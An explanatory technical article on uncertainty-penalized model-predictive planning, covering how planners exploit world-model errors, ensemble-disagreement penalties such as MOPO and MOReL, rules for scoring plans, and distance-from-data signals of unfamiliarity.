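# Planning that penalizes world-model uncertainty to keep agents in familiar states

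## Why a planner leaves the situations its model was trained on

Uncertainty-penalized planning is a way to control a robot, vehicle or simulated agent that chooses its actions by predicting their results. The model that makes these predictions is trained on recorded experience and is reliable only in similar situations. A planner that searches for the best predicted result will therefore often choose a plan that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. To counter this, the method lowers a plan's score wherever the model is uncertain, which steers the agent back toward situations like those in the training data. Whether this works, and what drawbacks it has, depends a good deal on how the search goes wrong.

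### The planning loop

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a) over the next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r after action a in state s. Besides planning with such models, robotics groups use them to train and test controllers and to generate synthetic data, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes.

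When an agent sees through a camera, many world models work with a latent state, a compressed internal description of the image. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder Φ to turn an image o into a latent state z = Φ(o), and a second network f to predict the next latent state, f(z, a), after an action a. Training adjusts f until its prediction is close to the encoding of the next recorded image. Training therefore covers only one-step predictions from recorded states and actions, but the planner uses f to predict many steps ahead under actions that were not recorded.

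Model-predictive control (MPC) uses the model to choose actions. The controller reads the current state and draws a batch of candidate action sequences. It runs each sequence through the model, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. The resulting chain of predicted states is called a rollout. The controller scores each rollout, either by summing the predicted rewards or by measuring how far the last predicted state is from a goal. It then executes only the first action or actions of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) used 200 candidate sequences of 125 steps each for a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright, and replanned a hundred times per simulated second.

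The controller can't try every action sequence, so it needs a search method. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws sequences from a bell curve, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, refits the curve to those, and repeats. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) gives pseudocode. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses a typical setting, which is 30 rounds of 300 sequences with 30 kept each round. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), introduced in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), instead takes a weighted average of all the sampled sequences as its plan. In the version described in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), each sequence has weight exp(−J/T), where J is its predicted cost and T is a temperature. A low temperature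 puts nearly all the weight on the lowest-cost sequences. Both methods choose a plan by predicted cost alone.

### Why search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each of which would actually earn 10 points. The model's predictions are unbiased, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 100 predictions is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the planner picks a plan with a predicted return of about 15 and earns 10. Comparing 1,000 plans widens the gap, because the highest prediction rises to about 16.5 while the actual return stays at 10.

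All the plans so far were equally good, so the model's errors made the planner's predictions inaccurate but didn't lead it to a worse plan. They can do so when some plans have larger errors than others, as happens in a world model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) assumes that such models become less accurate further from their training data. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans keep to familiar states, with a true return of 10 and a typical error of 1, and the other 100 lead somewhere unfamiliar, with a true return of 8 and a typical error of 4. The highest predicted return will be about 13.2 among the familiar plans and about 18 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, even though it is worse, because the model's predictions for it are less accurate. Subtracting twice the typical error from each prediction would reverse the order, giving the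 best familiar plan a score of about 11.2 and the best unfamiliar one about 10.

Statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which concerns decision rules chosen with predictive models, warns that neither accuracy, nor calibration, nor a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data is enough to rule out such spurious gains. In planning, the effect is usually called model exploitation, the tendency to select plans whose predicted value is inflated by model error.

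Lutter and colleagues trained models on one to five hours of recorded motion from five simulated bodies, planned with CEM, and compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward the agent obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did with learned models. For a humanoid figure, it overestimated at almost every step. The search had found actions that the model predicted would let the humanoid float in midair. In a task where a ball on a string must land in a cup, the planner tried to pass the ball through the cup's bottom. The model generally reproduced that collision in ordinary rollouts, but the search found particular actions for which it failed.

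Tian and colleagues measured the effect by executing CEM's current plan after every round of search in Wall, a navigation task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept dropping. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost 14% to 68% of their solved problems this way, and the other six lost at most 8%.

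These figures seem to contradict Agrawal and colleagues, but the two studies agree on the task and model they share, a maze task called PointMaze. There, Agrawal and colleagues found practically no gap between predicted and simulated results for CEM, and Tian and colleagues found that CEM lost none of its 50 solved problems. Agrawal and colleagues did find a large gap for planners that follow the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the actions most improve the score. Sampling therefore offers some protection on some tasks, but it would be a mistake to count on it elsewhere.

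### How errors grow along a rollout

Errors also accumulate over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. If the model adds an error ε at every step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor L per step, the total after H steps can reach ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). With an error of 1 centimeter per step, the total after 25 steps is at most 25 centimeters if L = 1, but can reach 4.7 meters if L = 1.2.

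Even this is optimistic, because it holds ε constant. As a rollout drifts away from the training data, each new step is less accurate than the last. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) observe in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* that long-term predictions often leave the range of the training data and then become essentially arbitrary, although a model without a measure of its own uncertainty assigns them the same confidence as any others. A rollout can also drift into physically impossible states. For instance, if the model describes a pole's angle by its sine and cosine, every real observation lies on a circle, and nothing in the data determines what the model predicts off it. Lutter and colleagues describe the learned dynamics in such states as random and report that optimizers commonly exploit them.

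Replanning limits this growth, because every new rollout starts from a state the agent has actually reached. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) gives this as the advantage of MPC and heavy computation as its drawback. But replanning does not make the next choice of plan any less prone to overestimates. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Tian and colleagues recorded 70% success with replanning, and 81% when they also penalized plans whose actions did not match the ones a small second network inferred from the predicted states.

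### Uncertainty, disagreement and familiarity

To penalize uncertainty, a planner needs a numerical estimate of it. Uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric, and only epistemic uncertainty marks a state as unfamiliar, because it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, which more data would not reduce. A robot faces aleatoric uncertainty on a windy field it has crossed a thousand times, and epistemic uncertainty on a kind of ground it has never touched.

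A single network can express aleatoric uncertainty by predicting a spread along with an average. That spread is no guide to familiarity, however: Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that it takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. Their answer is an ensemble, several models trained on the same task with different starting weights or data samples. They used five, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded data. Where data are plentiful, the members are forced to similar predictions. Where data are missing, each extrapolates in its own way. Disagreement, the extent to which their predictions differ, serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For K members with predictions μ₁ to μ_K and average μ̄, a common formula is the variance

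D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)².

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) explains why aleatoric noise has little effect on this number. Each member learns to predict the average outcome, so with enough data all of them converge on the same average, even if the outcomes vary widely.

Disagreement could fail to reveal one kind of error. On the Wall task, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images. Members trained on the same faulty labels might well make the same wrong prediction, and caution about missing data would not help then.

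"Familiar" can describe a state, such as a car's position and speed on a road the data cover. It can also describe a state together with an action, since a sudden full turn of the wheel at that speed may be unfamiliar even if the road is not. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this second sense, dividing state-action pairs into known and unknown. Or it can describe a whole trajectory, which may be new even when each step is ordinary. When Tian and colleagues confined every action in the cube task to the range of the training data, the share of solved problems that the final plan lost stayed at 16%. For 95% of the failing plans in that task, the predicted end state lay as close to the training data as a real image would. A check on single actions and final states would have missed these plans. Unless the context makes a wider sense plain, a familiar state here means a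 state, or a state and action, that the training data cover well.

### From averaging over models to penalizing uncertainty

The same disagreement signal has three uses, which the literature does not always distinguish. First, a planner can subtract it from the score of each candidate plan while the agent is operating, which is the use covered here. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much predicted reward the planner gives up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. Second, a training procedure can subtract the signal from the reward while it shapes a policy, a fixed rule that maps states to actions. Results from this kind of training are only indirect evidence about planning, because the caution is built into the policy before deployment and the agent does not search for new plans as it operates. Third, an algorithm can add the signal as a bonus, so that the agent seeks out what the model cannot yet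 predict. Plan2Explore, by Sekar and colleagues, sends a simulated agent toward high disagreement without any task reward, trains the world model on what the agent finds there, and only later uses the model for particular tasks.

Early methods averaged over the model's uncertainty rather than penalizing or rewarding it. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, trains a policy rather than planning at deployment, but it set the pattern for what followed. It was designed to address model bias, which *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) defines as picking one of many plausible models and treating it as certainly correct. PILCO uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions have a variance that grows away from the data, and in effect averages over every dynamics function that fits. Deisenroth and colleagues report 94.52% learning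 success on a simulated pole swing-up with this uncertainty included and 0% without it.

Averaging over the model's uncertainty does not always make a planner cautious, however. PILCO's cost levels off at 1 far from the target, so an outcome there cannot be much worse than predicted but could be better. A wide spread of possible outcomes is then more likely than a narrow one to reach the low-cost region, so the method prefers uncertain states. Close to the target, it prefers more certain ones. Deisenroth and colleagues consider the preference for uncertain states an advantage because it produces exploration early in learning, but it would be a defect in an agent that must stay in familiar states.

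PETS, the 2018 system of Chua and colleagues, brought the averaging into MPC. For each candidate plan, it simulates 20 copies of the agent with an ensemble of five networks and averages their total rewards. It uses CEM to search for the plan with the highest average. Models that represented both kinds of uncertainty did best on nearly all of its tasks, and single networks without any measure of uncertainty did worst. But PETS does not penalize a plan when the networks disagree about it. If four networks predict a return of 0 for a plan and the fifth predicts 100, the mean is 20, so the plan beats one for which all five predict 19. This is tolerable in PETS because it records every outcome and retrains after each trial, so a misjudged plan at least yields data that correct the model. Averaging alone does not stop planners from exploiting model errors, since the planners that produced the humanoid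 floating in midair also averaged over five networks.

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such corrections, and explicit penalties for this setting appeared in 2020. Yu and colleagues lower the reward in proportion to estimated model error, so a policy can still take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Kidambi and colleagues use a hard threshold instead, and any step into the unknown region ends the simulated episode with a large penalty. Both methods apply the penalty while training a policy, and using it during planning raises two empirical questions.

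A better task score does not show that the agent stays in familiar states, since an agent may score well in places its model has never seen. Avoiding unfamiliar states can also reduce the agent's reward. Kidambi and colleagues concede that their test can flag a state as unknown even where the model is accurate, and an unfamiliar plan may be the better one. Suppose one of the unfamiliar plans in the earlier example were actually worth 14 points. After the deduction of twice its error, it would typically score 6, so the planner would choose a familiar plan scored at 11.2, and the agent would collect 10 points instead of 14.

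## How the predictions of several models are combined into a cautious score

An ensemble yields several predictions for each candidate plan, but a search method such as CEM can only rank plans by a single score. The rule that turns the predictions into that score determines how cautious the planner is. Suppose five models predict the return, or total reward, of three plans. They predict 10, 10, 11, 9.5 and 9.5 for plan A; 14, 12, 9, 13 and 12 for plan B; and 24, 20, 18, 2 and 6 for plan C. Plan C has the highest average and by far the widest spread. Depending on the rule, a planner could choose any of the three.

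### Rules that score a plan by its predicted returns

Suppose K models predict returns R₁ to R_K for a plan, with average R̄ and standard deviation S = √((1/K) Σₖ (Rₖ − R̄)²). The common rules score the three plans as follows.

| Rule | Score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | R̄ | 10 | 12 | 14 | C |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | R̄ − S | 9.5 | 10.3 | 5.5 | B |
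| Lower confidence bound, λ = 2 | R̄ − 2S | 8.9 | 8.7 | −3.0 | A |
| Largest pairwise disagreement, λ = 1 | R̄ − (max Rₖ − min Rₖ) | 8.5 | 7 | −8 | A |
| Average of the worst two | mean of the two lowest Rₖ | 9.5 | 10.5 | 4 | B |
| Worst-case member | min Rₖ | 9.5 | 9 | 2 | A |
| Hard cut-off | R̄ if S ≤ 5, otherwise failure | 10 | 12 | failure | B |

PETS uses the plain average, so it would choose C even though two of the five models predict less for C than any model predicts for A.

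The lower confidence bound subtracts λ times the standard deviation from the average. Plan C's average is 2 points above B's, but its standard deviation is 6.8 points larger, so B outscores C once λ exceeds 2/6.8, or about 0.29. Plan A overtakes B at about 1.78. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which with five models raises the result by 12% and lowers the two switching points to 0.26 and 1.59. With λ = 1.7, a planner would therefore choose B when dividing by K and A when dividing by K − 1. Subtracting λ times the variance, S², has a larger effect, moving the switching points to 0.03 and 0.8, because squaring shrinks standard deviations below 1 and magnifies those above it.

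Penalizing the standard deviation also lowers a plan's score when one prediction is unusually high. Suppose the models predict 12, 12, 12, 12 and 32 for a fourth plan, D. All five predictions are higher than those for A, yet with λ = 1 plan D scores 8 and A scores 9.5. Rejecting D is hard to justify if the aim is a good return. But if the aim is to keep the agent in familiar states, the outlying 32 suggests that D leads somewhere the data do not cover, in which case the four predictions of 12 aren't trustworthy either.

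Rules that use only the lowest predictions never rank D below A. The simplest takes the worst-case member, the model that predicts the lowest return for the plan. One version of robust imitative planning, a method for self-driving cars, scores plans this way. A milder rule averages the worst fraction of the predictions, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If R₍₁₎ is the lowest prediction, R₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on, then

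CVaR = (1/m) (R₍₁₎ + R₍₂₎ + … + R₍ₘ₎),

where m/K is the chosen fraction. Setting m = K gives the plain average, and m = 1 gives the worst-case member. In the example, plan B's single poor prediction of 9 puts it below A in the worst case. With m = 2, the next prediction of 12 pulls B's score up to 10.5, and B wins.

Using the worst-case member leaves no λ to set, but the number of models plays much the same role. If the predictions were independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest would lie on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the center with five models, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. Adding models therefore makes the planner more cautious even if the new models are just like the old ones. The largest pairwise disagreement also grows, from 2.3 standard deviations with five models to 3.7 with twenty, whereas the standard deviation barely changes. In *Revisiting Design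 Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found that, for penalties on predicted next states, adding models shifted those that take a maximum far more than the standard deviation. A λ tuned for five models may therefore be badly wrong for ten if the penalty takes a maximum.

A hard cut-off treats a plan as a failure once its uncertainty passes a threshold. With a threshold of 5 on S, plan C is ruled out and B is chosen because its average is higher than A's. With a threshold of 1, only A remains. Uncertainty below the threshold doesn't affect a plan's score, so with a threshold of 5, a planner would choose a plan with a spread of 4.9 over a more certain one for an extra hundredth of a point of reward, but would reject a plan with a spread of 5.1 however high its reward.

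The arithmetic in all these rules takes little compute compared with running every plan through K models instead of one. The average, the standard deviation and the minimum take one or two passes over K numbers, and CVaR requires sorting them. For returns, the largest pairwise disagreement is the highest prediction minus the lowest. For predicted states, which are vectors, the planner has to compare all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five models and 190 for twenty.

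### Penalties on each predicted step

Many published penalties compare the models' predictions one step at a time instead of comparing returns. At each step of a rollout they compute an uncertainty u(s, a) from the predicted next states and subtract it from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

The best-known formulas come from MOPO and MOReL, which apply them while training a policy. A planner can use the same formulas.

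MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, computes the largest pairwise disagreement

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖,

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that model i predicts and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. With an ensemble of four, there are six pairs to compare. If the result exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the simulated agent moves to an artificial state, HALT, which it can never leave. HALT pays −κ at every step. If the method discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, this adds up to −κ/(1 − γ), or −100 for κ = 1 and γ = 0.99. When κ equals the largest reward or loss possible in one step, HALT is as bad as the worst possible future.

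This construction doesn't work unchanged for a planner with a short horizon. Suppose the planner looks 25 steps ahead without discounting. A plan that enters the unknown region at step 5 spends the remaining 20 steps in HALT and loses 20κ, while one that enters at step 25 loses nothing. Applying a fixed penalty on entry would close that gap.

The size of the penalty matters as well. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the rollout in the same way but gives zero reward from then on. This deters the agent only if continuing would have brought positive total reward. In a task that subtracts one point per step until the agent finishes, ending early would avoid further losses, so the cut-off would make the agent favor plans that reach unknown states.

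MOPO's penalty uses different information. Each of its networks predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward, with a mean μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ that describes the predicted spread. Yu and colleagues take the largest spread that any network predicts:

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖_F,

where the subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They chose the maximum over the average to be more conservative. They call u a standard deviation, although Σᵢ is the symbol for a covariance. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) writes the same penalty with σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. Anyone reusing a published λ has to check which of the two the code computes.

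MOPO's penalty formula contains no means, so it doesn't measure how much the models disagree about what will happen. On the robot's familiar windy field, for example, all five models might predict the same next position with a standard deviation of 3. On ground the robot has never touched, they might predict positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty, taken as a standard deviation, would be 3 on the familiar field and 0.1 on the unfamiliar ground, although the largest pairwise disagreement would be 0 on the field and 4 on the unfamiliar ground.

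Yu and colleagues meant their penalty to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and acknowledged that it has no theoretical guarantee. Lu and colleagues later labeled it "Max Aleatoric". *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps that label but says the penalty captures both kinds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated from ensemble disagreement, which fits the general idea but not Yu and colleagues' formula.

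The formula appears to measure only aleatoric uncertainty, but it can also reflect epistemic uncertainty indirectly, in two ways. First, a network trained to give the recorded data a high probability will predict a wide spread wherever its average prediction fits badly. In a simulator without randomness, a wide spread must therefore reflect a poor fit, and Lu and colleagues note that research on these methods had until then used only deterministic environments. Second, a network's predicted spread is arbitrary far from the data, as Chua and colleagues warned, so the largest spread among several networks will often be large there. Neither effect is dependable for a robot in a noisy environment. The penalty is still used, for example in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026).

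### Separating disagreement from noise

When each model predicts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction splits into two parts:

total variance = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)².

The term with σₖ² is the average predicted noise, and the term with the means measures how much the models disagree. The total is 9 + 0 on the windy field and 0.01 + 2 on the unfamiliar ground, so a planner that penalizes the total would still treat the windy field as riskier, even though it is familiar. To measure unfamiliarity alone, the planner has to drop the noise term.

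Lu and colleagues call the total variance, including noise, the ensemble variance. They ran an automated search for the best penalty, weight, rollout length and number of models in twelve simulated tasks. The best settings it found used the square root of the ensemble variance in six tasks, the variance itself in three and MOPO's penalty in the other three. None used the largest pairwise disagreement. Taking the square root made a difference by itself. Without the square root, the variance never gave high scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but it brought significant gains for HalfCheetah, a running robot. These policies learned in advance from noise-free simulators, so the results don't show that including the noise term helps in a noisy world, or that the same formulas would work best for a planner.

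PETS allows the same split over a whole rollout. If each of its 20 simulated copies of the agent keeps one of the five models throughout, there are four copies per model. The average variance within these groups estimates the noise, and the variance between the group averages estimates the disagreement. The separation is imperfect because averaging only four copies leaves a quarter of the noise variance in each group average. A noise variance of 8 would therefore add about 2 to the apparent disagreement.

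The Jensen-Rényi divergence compares whole predicted distributions. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) uses it in the exploration mode of a vehicle planner, which has a separate mode for deployment. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and here it takes the form H₂(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx. The divergence is the entropy of the models' pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all the models predict the same distribution, pooling changes nothing and the divergence is zero, however noisy that distribution is. If they disagree, the pooled distribution is more spread out than the separate ones.

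For bell curves the integrals have an exact solution, which spares the planner a slow estimate by random sampling. Define

G(i, j) = |Φ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ ΔᵀΦ⁻¹Δ), with Φ = Σᵢ + Σⱼ and Δ = μᵢ − μⱼ.

Here |Φ| is the determinant of Φ. The divergence is then

D = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ G(i, j)] + (1/K) Σᵢ log G(i, i).

The double sum has 25 terms for five models. D is 0 on the windy field and about 1.61 on the unfamiliar ground.

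The value 1.61 is the logarithm of 5, the highest D that five models can reach when they predict equal spreads and differ only in their means. Once their predictions no longer overlap, D stops rising, so disagreements of one meter and one kilometer can get the same penalty. That is acceptable for a threshold but awkward for a penalty that planners weigh against reward. D also measures disagreement relative to predicted noise. If the five models on the unfamiliar ground had each predicted a standard deviation of 30 instead of 0.1, D would drop to about 0.001, although the variance of their means would still be 2. Predicted spreads are arbitrary away from the data, so they could be large enough there to mask unfamiliarity.

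It is sometimes better to penalize noise too. In deployment mode, Kim and colleagues drop the divergence and penalize the variance of samples drawn from the models, which includes uncertainty from both noise and lack of data. They argue that a robot should avoid a state with unpredictable outcomes even if it has plenty of data there. This is sensible for preventing accidents, but a high penalty may then reflect noise rather than unfamiliarity.

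### Choices within each rule

A planner can measure how much the models disagree about next states or about returns, and one can be high while the other is low. If the models disagree about how a curtain behind a robot will move, a penalty on next-state disagreement rises even though the task is unaffected. If the robot sets a cup down near a table's edge, predictions that differ by a centimeter can mean the difference between success and a broken cup. The predicted returns then differ widely, while the distance between the predicted states is small. That distance also adds meters to radians, so its size depends on the choice of units unless the designer rescales them. Disagreement about next states is still the more direct measure for keeping an agent in familiar states, because models can agree that a plan will earn 10 points while disagreeing completely about where it leads.

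The worst-case rule leaves open whether one model applies to the whole plan or the planner picks the worst model again at each step. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 5 and then 1, and another predicts 1 and then 5. Both predict a return of 6, so the worst case over whole plans is 6. The worst case at each step gives 1 + 1 = 2, a return that neither model predicts. In general,

Σₜ minₖ rₖ,ₜ ≤ minₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ,

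where rₖ,ₜ is the reward that model k predicts at step t, so choosing again at each step is never less pessimistic. It is also much more expensive to compute exactly, because the choice of model affects the next state. Five models and 25 steps allow about 3 × 10¹⁷ different sequences of models, compared with five rollouts if each model applies throughout.

One reason to keep the same model throughout, given by Chua and colleagues, is that the true dynamics don't change from step to step. But a learned model may be accurate on a straight road and wrong in a curve, so the most dangerous errors along a route may come from different models. One version of PETS switches models at random, which instead lets the errors partly cancel. If each model's reward predictions are off by a constant amount, with standard deviation σ across models, the predicted returns over 25 steps have a standard deviation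 of 25σ when every simulated copy keeps its model, but only 5σ when each copy draws a new one at every step. Chua and colleagues found that such details made only a minor difference to performance. But PETS averages the returns, whereas a planner that subtracts λS would, in this example, apply a penalty five times larger when copies keep their models.

Penalties on individual steps raise the further question of how to combine them over a plan. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, add up the variance of the predicted next states and score each candidate by

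Σₜ rₜ − α Σₜ uₜ,

where α plays the role of λ. They look several steps ahead because errors over a single step are often small, so a one-step estimate may not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Wang and colleagues use this cautious score only to generate simulated training data; when the agent acts in its real environment during training, they reverse the sign and seek uncertainty.

The alternative to summing is to take the largest uncertainty along the plan, which is in effect what a threshold at each step does. Suppose one plan has an uncertainty of 0.1 at each of 25 steps, and another has an uncertainty of 2 at one step and none elsewhere. The first plan has the larger sum (2.5 against 2) but the smaller maximum (0.1 against 2), so a planner that penalizes the sum prefers the second plan, and one that penalizes the maximum prefers the first. Summing suits tasks where small errors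 build up, and the maximum suits tasks where one bad step can cause a crash. Summing also penalizes disagreements that cancel out over the plan. In the two-model example above, the standard deviation of the predicted reward is 2 at each step, for a total penalty of 4λ, although the models agree exactly on the return.

### One planning step, written out

The following steps combine CEM with an ensemble of K models and the lower confidence bound. They produce one action.

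1. Observe the current state s₀. Center a bell curve over sequences of H actions on the previous plan, shifted forward by one step.
2. Draw N action sequences from the curve.
3. Run each sequence through every model separately. Start model k at s₀, apply the actions in order, add each predicted reward to Rₖ, and feed each predicted state back into the same model.
4. Compute R̄ and S from R₁ to R_K, and give the sequence the score R̄ − λS.
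5. Refit the bell curve to the M sequences with the highest scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.
7. Execute the first action of the sequence with the highest score, then return to step 1.

Only step 4 changes if the designer prefers the worst-case member or CVaR. The designer has to set λ separately, which is difficult if trial runs are dangerous.

With 30 rounds of 300 sequences, each 25 steps long, the planner makes 1,125,000 predictions to choose one action with five models, compared with 225,000 with a single model. Kim and colleagues avoid most of the delay by computing the predictions of all the models in one batch on a graphics processor. Given enough hardware, the prediction time doesn't depend on the number of models. In deployment, their planner evaluates 5,000 sequences of 35 steps with five small networks, or 875,000 predictions, for each control update,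 with an update every tenth of a second.

A penalty on next states changes step 3 as well, because the planner has to compare the models' predictions at every step. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, do this with MPPI while the agent is operating. Their planner follows the average of the models' predictions and subtracts

λ maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

from the reward at each step. Following the average needs just one rollout per plan, but it can produce a state that no model predicts. If half the models predict that a ball will pass to the left of a post and half to the right, the average sends it straight into the post.

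The penalty also covers only the steps the planner simulates. Park and Levine observe that a penalty applied at test time prevents only short-term deviations from the data. An action can seem harmless within the planning horizon and still cause a walking robot to lose its balance later. By the time the models' predictions begin to diverge, the robot may be unable to recover.

### Errors that all the models share

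Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all make. Suppose model k predicts the true return plus a shared error b and its own error eₖ. The difference between two predictions is then eᵢ − eⱼ, because b cancels. If a fifth plan is worth 8 points but the models predict 18, 18, 18.5, 17.5 and 18, every rule in the table above will rank it ahead of A, B and C. Raising λ doesn't help, because the five predictions are closer together than those for plan A. Adding models with the same flaw doesn't help either, because their average just gets closer to the true return plus b.

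Models can share errors for several reasons, one of which is that they may all lack the same input. The vehicle model that Kim and colleagues use describes speed and turning but leaves out roll and pitch, so no member can represent a car that is tipping over. Faulty labels, like those in the Wall task, can cause the same error in every model trained on them. Networks can also treat a new situation as a familiar one. Lu and colleagues found that penalties could assign high certainty to points far from the training data. They relate this to feature collapse, in which a network represents very different inputs in similar ways. If every member does this, they will all give the answer that was right for the familiar case.

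The way a designer makes the models differ limits what their disagreement can show. Kim and colleagues vary only the starting weights, Kidambi and colleagues also vary the order of the training data, and Chua and colleagues train each network on its own resample of the data. But these resamples all come from one dataset, so none of them contains a situation that the dataset lacks.

MOPO's penalty can rise even when all the models make the same error, because it depends on the spread each model predicts rather than on differences between models. If all the networks are too small to capture a complicated collision that appears often in the data, they may predict the same wrong average, but each will have learned to predict a wide spread, which raises the penalty. This doesn't happen where the data are absent or consistently mislabeled.

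The search makes errors shared by all the models more important. A penalty on disagreement removes many plans that only some of the models overrate, so a larger proportion of the overrated plans that still score well will be ones that all the models overrate. The ensemble's predictions alone cannot distinguish these from good plans.

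## Two signals of unfamiliarity: sparse data and disagreeing models

Disagreement among an ensemble's models can't reveal an error they all make, but the training data can show where such errors are likely. If no recorded example lies near a predicted state and action, the prediction is an extrapolation, even if the models agree. A planner can therefore penalize distance from the data instead of disagreement, or penalize both. The two signals often rise together, because models tend to disagree where data are sparse, but either can be high while the other is low.

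### A gap and a wedge

Suppose a cart runs along a track, and a model predicts the speed that a fixed push gives it at position x. The data contain 100 pushes spread evenly between 0 and 1 meter and 100 between 2 and 3 meters, with none in between. The true speed changes in a straight line with x, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters per second. Engineers who know about the straight line fit one to each of several such datasets. At position x, the speeds predicted by the fitted lines have a standard deviation of

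0.1 × √(1/200 + (x − 1.5)²/216.7),

where 1.5 is the average recorded position and 216.7 is the sum of the squared distances from it. This comes to 0.012 at 3 meters, where there are data, and 0.007 at 1.5 meters, in the middle of the gap. The models agree best at the point on the track that is farthest from any recorded push.

If the track is uniform, the models are also accurate in the gap. If a patch of ice covers the middle of the gap, they are all wrong there but agree just as closely. The nearest recorded push is half a meter away in both cases, so a penalty on distance would keep the cart out of the gap on both tracks, although only the icy one requires it.

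Neural networks are less constrained than straight lines, so their predictions would usually differ in the gap, but they would still agree wherever their curves cross. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared penalties in one dimension and found that the disagreement between the two members of an ensemble had local minima away from the data.

Conversely, models can disagree where data is dense. Suppose a ball dropped onto a wedge ends up 1 meter to the left if it lands left of the edge, and 1 meter to the right otherwise. The recorded drops are a millimeter apart, but the camera that measured them is off by about a centimeter. Five models place the edge at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 centimeters. For a drop at 50.5 centimeters, three predict right and two predict left, a disagreement of about 1.1 meters. More data would narrow the zone of disagreement, but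 a robot that can't place the ball to within a centimeter should still aim away from the edge.

| Data nearby? | Models | Example | Planner that penalizes disagreement | Planner that penalizes distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agree | Cart at 0.5 meters | Pursues reward | Pursues reward |
| Yes | Disagree | Ball near the wedge's edge | Aims away from the edge | Takes no account of the edge |
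| No | Agree | Cart in the gap, straight-line models | Crosses the gap | Stays out of the gap |
| No | Disagree | Cart in the gap, neural networks | Stays out of the gap | Stays out of the gap |

### Estimating how well the data cover a point

The most direct estimate of unfamiliarity is the distance to the nearest recorded state and action. It needs no training, but the designer has to decide how many meters count as much as one radian, and the search is slow. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 2,336,736 frames for Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. CEM makes 45,000 predictions per plan in that setup, so comparing each one with every frame would take about 105 billion distance calculations.

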